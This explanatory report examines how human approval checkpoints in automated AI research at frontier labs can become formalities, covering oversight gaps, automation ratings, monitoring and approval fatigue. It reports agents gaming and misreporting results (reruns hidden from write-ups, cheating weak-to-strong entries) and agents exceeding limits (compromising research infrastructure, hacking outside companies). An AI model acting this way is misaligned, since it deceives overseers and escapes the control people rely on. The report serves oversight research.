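# Keeping human checkpoints meaningful in automated machine learning research

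## What is a human checkpoint, and when does approval mean something?

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer writes. Its best-known products are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A handful of companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the strongest ones. Until recently, people did nearly all the work of building them, but agents now do much of the coding and experimenting. Agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, running code and using tools by themselves. Using AI to do parts of AI development is called automated AI research.

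People keep a say in the process at certain points. An engineer reads a change to the code before it goes in, a manager signs off a training run that will occupy a great many chips for weeks, an executive decides whether the finished model goes on sale. Each of these is a human checkpoint: a point in model development where work needs a person's approval to continue. (Engineers also use the word "checkpoint" for a file of saved model weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which is a different thing altogether.)

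A formally required human checkpoint can have very little effect. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies keep lists of what their AI systems may do and how much human approval each action needs. They also warn that such a list may not match practice, because exceptions can be easy to get and approval can be "perfunctory".

### How a model comes into being

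Work on a new model starts with choosing what to try. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop that included staff of the leading companies, lists this choice among the tasks of research scientists, who form hypotheses, rank ideas and divide up the computing power, while research engineers write code, watch experiments, fix bugs and assemble datasets. AI also has some ability to make this choice. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and others in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on standard tests, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

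A language model first learns from an enormous body of text, which somebody has to collect and then filter to remove duplicates, junk and anything else the company does not want. Other language models now make this kind of judgment at very large scale, according to Toner and colleagues.

Engineers, or their agents, also write the code that will train and test the model. Alphabet told investors early in 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code. They usually submit each change as a pull request, which somebody reviews before it merges into the shared codebase. Small experiments let the team try an idea where failure wastes little time or compute. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes, describes two rehearsals that come before a big run. A smoke run checks that the parts of the system connect. A canary run uses the real data and settings under strict limits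 to check, for instance, that the model's error falls as it should.

The large training run, called pre-training, then adjusts the model's weights using the whole dataset. These runs take months of planning and dedicated hardware, so mistakes that reach this stage are expensive to undo. In post-training, which comes later, engineers give the model tasks, grade its attempts and adjust the weights towards those that scored well. The environments for these tasks are software, and one company employee told the workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand of them, far more than he could have made himself.

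Evaluation overlaps with all of this. Testers measure what the model can do and how it misbehaves, then compare the results with the company's safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Release to customers comes last, and Toner and colleagues found that researchers often use a new model internally before then. If a company's only checkpoint is at release, the model may therefore have written code for its successor before reaching that checkpoint.

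### Six phases, and ratings from 0 to 5

In practice, research doesn't follow that order so neatly. Writing code for experiments, for example, happens at several stages, which is one reason Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, sorts the work differently. (O\*NET is a US government database that describes about 1,000 occupations by their tasks.) It divides AI research into more than sixty tasks under six headings, which Envisioning's glossary entry *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. "Run", for instance, includes watching training runs and fixing them when they go wrong, keeping the computing clusters working, and keeping the public service stable.

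The phases recur inside each stage. Filtering a dataset involves deciding what to exclude, designing the filter, writing the code, running it, inspecting the output and reporting to colleagues. A person may approve the decision about what to exclude and never see the inspection of the output.

Epoch AI also rates each task by how far current AI automates it:

| Rating | What AI contributes | What the person does |
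|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | All of the work |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polish | The work, much as before |
| 2, assists | Real speed-ups or improvements on parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Large chunks of the task, under close direction | Makes the calls and joins the pieces together |
| 4, leads | Most of the task, end to end, from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves outputs |
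| 5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

The three researchers estimated the ratings themselves and call them "quite subjective". The scale is still useful for seeing where the nature of approval changes. Up to level 3, the person who approves the work has also steered it and knows it firsthand. At level 4, approval becomes a separate step, taken by someone who asked for a result and received it. At level 5, no checkpoint remains within the task, so a company that wants one has to put it before the task starts or before anyone uses the output.

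A company does not have to remove its checkpoints when its agents become more capable. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, for example by requiring even a very capable agent to consult its user before each step. Their scale is based on the user's role, which ranges from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

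### Approving an action, approving a result, and watching

An agent may stop partway through a task to ask a person to approve an action, such as deleting a folder, installing a package or starting a job on the cluster. Approval of a result comes at the end, when someone accepts or rejects a finished pull request, dataset or model. A person may also watch the agent work and interrupt if they see something wrong, in which case there is no fixed stopping point. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found people who followed the work as it happened, people who reviewed it afterwards, and people who set constraints in advance, which limits what there is to approve.

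These arrangements differ most when the person does nothing, because an agent that needs approval waits while a supervised agent carries on. Strictly speaking, supervision is therefore oversight without a human checkpoint, and it depends on somebody paying attention at the right moment.

According to the same course notes, the team that trained OPT-175B, a language model Meta released in 2022, worked this way. Its members spent large parts of the day watching the model's error curves. They paused unstable runs, restarted from saved weights, reduced the size of the training adjustments when the curves looked risky, and replaced faulty machines.

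Each arrangement also misses something. An agent can delete data or read a password file while writing a good program, and someone who reviews only the program won't find out. Someone who approves two hundred harmless commands learns almost nothing about whether the finished program is sound. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the rest the figure was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code did approve some risky actions less casually, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. These are self-reports from a convenience sample of developers at large, so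 the percentages may not hold inside an AI company. The more useful finding is that developers can review code carefully and still approve actions without close review.

In ordinary coding work, people have been moving from approving an agent's actions towards supervising it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced Claude Code users approved fewer steps and interrupted more often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that several subscription plans no longer default to manual approval of each action. This need not mean less oversight, because someone who interrupts at the right moment may catch more problems than someone who clicks through every prompt.

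### Oversight and the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define oversight in a way that covers all of these arrangements. Someone has oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it to produce the outputs they want. By this definition, a researcher who understands everything but can change nothing lacks oversight, as does a manager who can halt any run but cannot tell a good one from a bad one.

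They use this to define the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the development process needs and how much it gets. They distinguish both from oversight capacity, which is the expertise, staff time and tools a company could use to oversee the work if it chose to.

Some invented figures show why capacity needs its own name. Suppose a team's code changes need 40 hours of careful reading a week and get 30, a gap of 10. Agents then take over the coding, which frees 50 hours of people's time and doubles the volume of changes. The need rises to 80 hours, and the team now has 80 hours it could spend. If it spends all of them on reading, the gap closes. If the freed hours go into new experiments, the gap grows to 50. (Hours are a crude unit, of course; ten hours of reading by someone who cannot follow the code achieves very little.)

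Automation can narrow the gap in ways other than freeing time. Agents leave logs, written reasoning and other intermediate records, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's, although Chan and colleagues caution that the written reasoning can be misleading. A company can also monitor an agent continuously, which it could hardly do with its employees. AI tools may do some of the checking better or more cheaply than people. If AI systems come to make fewer errors than people, the work will need less oversight.

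On the other hand, agents produce more code, experiments and decisions per day than people do, and their results may be harder to follow. Researchers who give up hands-on work can lose the detailed knowledge of a codebase that lets them spot errors, and a company may employ fewer of them. AI systems may also make more errors than people because they lack ability, because an attacker has tampered with the training data, or because of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was for. Finally, faster progress raises the stakes of each decision, because training the next model could bring a much larger jump in capability than it does today.

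Chan and colleagues present these as possibilities to measure and do not say which side will prevail. Toner and colleagues expect human oversight to decline as AI takes on more of the research, because people will have fewer results they can read, less time to read them, and strong competitive pressure to move fast. They grant that close oversight would be possible in principle, but their forecast is about what companies will choose. That focus seems right, since much of the invented team's gap depended on how it used its spare hours.

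### Five conditions for a meaningful approval

An approver's needs follow fairly directly from the two halves of the definition. To understand a piece of work, an approver needs relevant evidence about it, time to study that evidence, and the competence to interpret it. A proposed comprehension audit, in which independent auditors examine the approver, would test that competence. To exercise informed control, the approver needs the authority to refuse, and the refusal has to take effect.

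Research on the oversight of AI products in use has reached much the same conclusions. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) ask whether overseers have the right information, whether they can detect the relevant cues in it and whether they interpret those cues correctly. They then ask whether overseers are able to act and whether a workable intervention exists. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) finds similar conditions in the European Union's AI Act, where Article 26(2) calls for competence, training, authority and support for people in oversight roles.

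Suppose an agent has filtered the dataset for a large training run, and an engineer must approve it before the run can start. The filter mistakenly left in many of the questions the company will later use to test the model, so the model will train on the answers and its test scores will be too high. A search for overlap between the dataset and the test questions would reveal the problem.

If the request contains only the agent's summary that filtering is complete and all checks have passed, the engineer has no evidence that would reveal the fault. If the overlap report arrives ten minutes before the run is due to start, she doesn't have time to read it. If she has the report and a full day but no experience with such searches, she may take a low count of exact matches as good news because she doesn't know that exact matching misses reworded copies. An engineer who knows this will spot the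 fault, but if her role only allows her to comment, her objection is filed and the run goes ahead. Even if she has full authority to refuse, her refusal achieves nothing if the launch script never checks for her answer or the agent resubmits the same data under another job name. On this last point, *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that tools let people distinguish between denying a single action and ruling out a whole approach.

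In the first three versions, the company's records would show a signed approval by a named engineer, and no one could detect the problem from the signature. The fourth is closer to what Gaube and colleagues call the illusion of human control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it.

The five conditions omit the overseer's state of mind, which research on oversight includes. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) restates the requirements of the 2024 paper as causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the means to intervene, and epistemic access is knowing enough to see when to intervene. Self-control requires that the overseer not be exhausted or drunk, for example, and fitting intentions require that she want to do the job properly. A company can attach the overlap report, clear the engineer's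 afternoon, train her, and make the launch script wait for her answer. It cannot supply diligence in the same way, so an engineer with all five conditions in place may still, at the end of a long week, approve the dataset without checking it properly.

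## Where do people still approve steps, from training data to release?

The engineer with the filtered dataset is hypothetical, and real approvals are harder to describe in such detail. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September progress report on agents in the company's own research, says that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI does not say who these people are or what they look at before they decide. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes people's remaining advantage in similar terms, as choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

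Both companies have also measured how much of their research is done by AI. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers may divide the work differently, so none of these figures describes the industry as a whole.

### Counting the work that AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of research automation in September 2026, based on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the procedure in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest. Claude then investigated how staff carry out these tasks and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

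By August, Claude led about 26% of the measured work (level 4), up from less than 1% in February. For that 26%, approval has become a separate step at the end. More than 90% of the measured work was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5.

Claude was used to measure its own contribution, which is an obvious weakness. A judge from the same family of models may share the worker's mistaken idea of how a task went. It may also credit Claude with a decision that two engineers made in conversation and never wrote down. It could also undercount Claude's contribution if staff don't record that an agent did the work. Anthropic could check for these errors by having staff rate a few hundred of the same tasks without seeing Claude's answers. The steep rise since February is harder to attribute to such errors than the 26% itself, provided the February figure came from comparable records.

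OpenAI measures agent activity by time. By mid-August, its research organisation was running agents for about 25 hours, or 3.1 eight-hour workdays, per workday of human labour. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The median researcher by usage now uses more than $600 of model output a day at the prices customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000. Agent hours and human hours aren't interchangeable, since an agent may spend all night on something a person would have dropped after ten minutes.

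OpenAI also had an agent classify whether researchers' tasks had succeeded. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This figure comes closer to measuring oversight because it counts tasks in which a person did something. But it leaves out tasks that failed or had an uncertain outcome, and it misses cases where a researcher read everything and found nothing to change.

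When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's six phases, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This only weakly supports the claim that people set the priorities. A plan may take up a paragraph and the code that carries it out several thousand lines, so planning would be a small share of the output even if the agents did all of it.

Epoch AI's own experiment suggests tighter limits on what agents can do alone. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can make a discovery comparable to one in a recent paper it has never seen. The test used the paper that introduced SDPO, a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of AI chip time, no internet access, and instructions to invent a technique that beat a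 strong existing one. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. At similar training times, and excluding gains the rules didn't allow, it achieved 15%.

Both agents also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, so luck could make a useless method look good. If chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will average about 1.5 points above the true value. The agents' transcripts show that they recognised this effect. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out, so the researchers had to check every result themselves.

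This was one task based on one paper, and both companies have since released newer models. The training data for two of those, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the SDPO paper, but both models still scored below the paper's result. This is compatible with the companies' figures, which mostly cover tasks within projects that people direct, because an agent can do most of the tasks in a project and still be unable to complete the project.

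That distinction also matters for the speed of research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slow parts of a job limit the speed of the whole. If AI makes half the work a hundred times faster but does not speed up the other half, the whole job goes less than twice as fast.

### Data curation

People have to decide which text to collect, what to throw away and in what proportions to mix the rest. AI does much of the preparation, creating data as well as filtering it. Owen and Bye count dataset creation among the things AI can do, pointing to the report on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. (An earlier version of the model wrote much of the material for R1's later training.)

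It is less clear who approves a finished dataset. OpenAI lists datasets alongside code under "build" in its breakdown of agents' work, but does not say who approves them.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* gives a more explicit example of data rules. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents devise ways to train small models out of faults such as deception and sycophancy. The agents could build their own training data, but the researchers' rules barred them from copying the behaviour of their own model or any other leading model, using a larger model to generate data, or taking anything from the tests that would score the result. Another copy of the same Claude model read the code and decided whether it complied, and the scoring software would not score any method that had not passed. The researchers decided what data was acceptable when they wrote the rules, and an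 AI system then made the check for overlap between training data and test questions that the invented engineer might have missed.

### Research code and experiments

Most decisions at this step are small, such as whether to merge a change, whether an experiment is worth its computing time, and whether to believe the result. Anthropic says that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from the low single digits before the coding tool Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Alphabet's figure for new code at Google is lower, at half, though the two companies may count differently.

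An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes to Anthropic's code for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. Anthropic describes the engineer's job as having become directing and reviewing. It is unclear from this whether a second person must also approve a change, as is common in software companies, or whether the engineer who requested it may be the only person to read it.

The evidence that engineer sees increasingly comes from AI as well. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that most people he meets at the leading companies code entirely through AI systems, and that they increasingly use AI to write the tests and check the code too (Clark, 2026). This is an insider's impression, unsupported by a count. If it is right, a report that all tests have passed may mean that one AI system's code passed tests that another AI system wrote.

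People see only a small fraction of what agents do as they work. Anthropic has one monitoring system that can block an action before it happens and another that examines finished work. IT之家 reports that the blocking system stopped about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. The other system selects about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to people.

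Some human review used to happen outside formal checkpoints. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours where researchers could get help with a broken experiment. Attendance has fallen in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them, because agents are good at this kind of troubleshooting. This does remove a bottleneck, as OpenAI says, but a colleague who helps fix an experiment also sees how the researcher set it up and may ask why.

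In open-source work, outsiders can sometimes see who contributed what. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that measures what AI systems can do, studied the speed records of NanoGPT, a public effort to train a small language model faster. Between late 2025 and early 2026, four records credited an AI agent, each time alongside a person. METR judged the agents' contributions "relatively shallow". Teams had built all four agents for this kind of research; they were not ordinary coding assistants.

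### What people did in two automated projects

In April 2026 Anthropic described a project in which agents did nearly all of the research, so the remaining human work stands out. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tells how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision. In this problem a weak model teaches a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The aim is for the strong model to perform as well as it can despite the poor teaching. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

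(strong model's score after weak teaching − teacher's score) ÷ (strong model's best possible score − teacher's score)

Two researchers spent seven days refining four known methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap between the teacher's score and the score the strong model could reach. The agents took five more days, 800 hours in total across the nine copies, and recovered 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. If the teacher got 60% of the questions right and the strong model could reach 80%, those results would correspond to scores of 64.6% and 79.4%.

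The agents came up with their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings. People deliberately chose a problem with a single objective score, chose the models and set up the scoring. They also gave each agent a different, rather vague starting point. Without these starting points, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress.

The researchers also checked the agents' work afterwards. One agent had bypassed the teacher and told the strong model to pick the most common answer to a maths problem, because that answer was usually correct. Another, which had to get a model to predict whether a piece of code worked, ran the code and read off the answer. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. They tested the best method on unfamiliar tasks, where it recovered 0.94 of the gap in maths and 0.47 in coding. They then applied it to Claude Sonnet 4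 on Anthropic's production systems and found no statistically significant improvement.

Besides setting the project's direction, people inspected the methods and tried the winning one at full scale. Without the inspection, the cheats would have counted as discoveries. The full-scale trial mattered because the 0.97 result came from two small models and might otherwise have been taken for a finding about large ones. Anthropic's later summary, which called direction-setting "the only meaningful role a human played", understates these contributions.

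Chen and colleagues gave agents more of the work in their study of ten common faults. Five agents at a time worked on one fault for up to 48 hours, proposing methods, training a small model and comparing scores. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers addressed, on average after 6.4 hours.

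The contest favoured the agents because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, and because the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, which chance alone would raise. In a separate, more informative comparison, thirty runs in which the agents started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which they chose their own direction.

People did, however, have a great deal of influence over how the work was scored. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method had closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and then takes a root. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent gains nothing by fixing the easy tests and ignoring the hard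 one. The researchers also found that when agents optimised for a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others. Whoever chose the tests had far more effect on the outcome than someone who approved only the finished methods would have had.

These choices may not stay with people for long. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. A Claude judge that knew how each session ended preferred the suggestion of the best November 2025 model to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and that of the best April 2026 model 64% of the time. The models are improving at a kind of decision that both companies still assign to people, but this doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic selected moments where the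 human choice had gone badly.

### Large training runs

Starting a large training run commits a company's scarcest resource, and at OpenAI only people decide whether to scale up or pause. The evidence for these decisions may include smaller trial runs and, once the large run is under way, its error curves. Agents now do some of the monitoring that once filled the days of Meta's OPT-175B team, and monitoring is among the uses of agents that grew noticeably at OpenAI between January and August 2026.

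Agents also repair training runs. After a routine upgrade at Anthropic, tens of thousands of training jobs began to crash. An engineer gave Claude a short description of the problem and access to the computing cluster. Anthropic says Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours instead of two to three days. The engineer's most consequential approval may have been the initial decision to give Claude access to a live cluster.

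People at OpenAI restricted training twice in summer 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service that supplies isolated software environments for training. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which models practise graded tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Both decisions were responses to an incident, so they are weak evidence of what a person must approve before an ordinary run.

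The second restriction came on 7 August, when early evidence suggested that the model Astra might have critical hacking abilities as OpenAI's safety framework defines them. From then on, Astra could run only in research environments with higher security. The following week, computing power for experiments with Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Other models' share rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. The restriction slowed work on Astra, but total computing in the training that OpenAI analysed hardly changed because researchers found other uses for the chips. To slow its research as a whole, a company would need a restriction that covers more than one model.

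Researchers at both companies have discussed using a shared measurement for such decisions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. Loss is often converted to "perplexity", and a perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

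In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic, publishing the company's loss curve and welcoming work on shared measures. But he warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't reflect what models learn through reinforcement learning, such as writing code and solving science problems, so two models with the same loss could have very different capabilities. These are still proposals, and no training run is yet subject to such a limit.

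### Evaluations

In testing, somebody chooses the tests, and somebody judges whether the results are good enough to go on. AI does much of the grading between those two decisions. Anthropic uses a Claude judge to decide whether coding sessions succeeded, OpenAI uses an agent for the same purpose, and some of the safety tests in Chen and colleagues' study use a language model to grade free-form answers.

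The final judgment can rest on little evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic based its assessment of the dangers of automated research mainly on a survey of 16 staff about their use of its model. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the small sample, the survey's framing and the lack of detail in the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also noted that AI could speed up research considerably, and add to the danger, long before it fully automated the work.

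A sample of 16 can miss a minority view entirely. Suppose 17% of a company's researchers think a model is dangerously capable, and 16 researchers drawn at random are surveyed. There is about a one in twenty chance that none of the 16 holds that view, so the survey would be unanimous.

Self-reports also have problems. When Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that the model Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. Its February report did not cover Mythos Preview; METR notes that the report's claims applied only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

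For the next risk report, in August, Anthropic gave the reviewers a private version and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.

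### First internal use

Before releasing a new model, a company decides when its staff and agents may use it and under what restrictions. Anthropic's chart of code output marks separate dates for internal access to Mythos Preview and for the model's release. OpenAI's decision to confine Astra to more secure environments shows that a company can set conditions at this step based on preliminary evidence.

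Alan Chan, lead author of *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, and Sam Manning, both researchers at the think tank GovAI, warned in the autumn of 2026 that such conditions are often missing. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Chan said at a briefing in Washington that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He added that the companies had not put internal safeguards in place, and that running models with cyber safeguards off was "potentially a factor" in recent incidents, though he did not point to a specific one.

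The companies' own statements support part of this. OpenAI said it had intentionally left its safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Its monitoring also failed to flag what they were doing. Anthropic said its models were running without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies. These were all tests, so they are weaker evidence about everyday internal use. There can also be a good reason to switch safeguards off, because a test of hacking ability underestimates a model that refuses to try. But the models got out in these cases, and whoever approves a test without safeguards needs better evidence that the model is contained.

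Outsiders rely heavily on the companies to disclose such episodes. Fortune (2026) reported in September that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had failed to disclose it.

### Public release

At the last step, a company decides whether to release the model, to which customers and with which safeguards. It has more evidence than at any earlier step, including test results it can compare with the thresholds in its safety framework. It can still decide against release this late, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after disappointing alignment tests.

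Chan warned reporters that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent the conditions in which the model has been running. An executive could then approve a release based on accurate test results for a version with its safeguards on, while the version inside the company runs without them.

Approval to release a model matters more when the developer publishes its weights for anyone to download, as Meta and DeepSeek have done, because the developer cannot recall those copies if it later finds a fault. A company that sells access through its own servers can still restrict or withdraw the model.

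OpenAI says it has moved safety work deeper into a model's development and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. If the company holds to this, whoever decides on release will have a record of the model's behaviour during training as well as its final scores.

### Permission lists and surveys

From the published accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI, the six steps look roughly like this.

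| Step | What needs a decision | Who decides | Evidence available | What AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data curation | What to collect, exclude and mix | Unclear | Unclear for production models | Filters text and creates data |
| Code and experiments | What to merge, run and believe | Engineers and researchers | Code, test results, automated reviews | Writes most of the code at Anthropic; reviews changes |
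| Large training runs | Whether to start, scale up or pause | "People", in OpenAI's account | Rehearsals, error curves, incident reports | Monitors and repairs runs |
| Evaluations | Which tests to use; whether the risk is acceptable | Company staff; METR reviews some of Anthropic's judgments | Test scores, staff surveys, usage data | Grades many of the results |
| First internal use | When to allow it and with which safeguards | Unclear | Sometimes only preliminary tests | Works on later models once it has access |
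| Public release | Whether to release, to whom and with which safeguards | "People", in OpenAI's account | Test results against the safety framework | Supplies part of the test evidence |

Companies could fill in the vague entries without giving away technical secrets. Two of the measures that Chan and colleagues propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* would help, one of which is a list of AI systems' permissions. For example, the list might allow an agent to start an experiment on up to eight chips by itself, require a team leader's approval for up to a thousand, and prohibit anything larger. Anyone with access to the cluster's job records could then check whether the company follows the list.

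The other measure is a survey of staff on how far they use AI in high-stakes decisions. It would reveal reliance on AI that a permission list cannot show. For example, a company may truthfully report that only its research director can approve a large training run, while the director reads only an agent's summary and follows its recommendation. METR's objections to the February survey would also apply here, so a company would have to ask far more than 16 people, and ask about particular decisions, for example who wrote the summary they read before the last large run and what else they opened.

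## Why does approval turn into a formality, and is it happening?

A research director who once read the results before approving a training run may come to rely on an agent's summary instead, without anyone deciding on the change. This can happen because there is too much to read, the last two hundred requests were fine, the agent is usually right, or a team is waiting for the run to start. The evidence is much better for some of these causes than for others.

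### More code than anyone can read

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If a colleague used to spend an hour a day reading that engineer's changes, reading them with the same care would now take eight hours, a full working day. If she has only three hours, she can read three-eighths of the code properly or all of it at nearly three times her old speed. The company's records could show the same approvals in either case.

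Hiring more engineers doesn't solve this if the new hires also direct agents, because each adds another eight hours of reading. The team would need one full-time reader for every engineer who produces code, up from one for every eight.

Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Lines are a better measure of a reviewer's workload, since she has to read them even if they achieve nothing. But a thousand lines of repetitive test code take less effort to review than fifty lines that change how a model samples its training data. If half of the additional code needed only a glance, the reading would take about four and a half hours a day instead of eight.

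The overseer of a running agent would have to follow more than the finished code. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists the agent's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it picks, the settings it passes to them, its exchanges with other components, and its outputs. All of this arrives quickly and in several places, and some of it changes or disappears before anyone can go back to it.

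Anthropic says human code review has become a new bottleneck. This is partly reassuring, because a queue suggests that reviewers are still spending time on something, whereas approvals that were a pure formality would cause no delay. It would be more worrying if the queue disappeared without more reviewers or better tools.

Public statements from other companies show how little a formal approval reveals about how closely anyone read the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 2026 keynote in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. "Approve" could mean an hour's study or a click. The paper also quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, known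 by the pseudonym roon, wrote that staff now have little choice but to ask a second copy of the Astra model to read what the first one produced. He thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. The two researchers were giving their own impressions, and neither Google nor OpenAI has published how much code its staff read.

### Prompts that are nearly always approved

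Coding agents can ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. A developer reads the first request, sees that it is harmless and approves it. The next few dozen are harmless too. Reading them has never changed her answer, so she learns that approving without reading gets the same result sooner. When a dangerous command comes up, the request looks like all the harmless ones, with the same box and button.

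Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 97 of them. To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, someone has to slip in a command they should refuse.

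Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command by giving 1,053 paid professional testers coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command.

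About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of all permission prompts. Testers and ordinary users are different groups, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that after 50 prompts a person is barely more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a routine one.

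The testers were not working on their own projects, and developers might have looked harder if their own files were at risk. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between groups of people, and those with long sessions may have differed in other ways. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated reviewer, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Still, even a large error in the result would not make such prompts a reliable way to stop a dangerous command.

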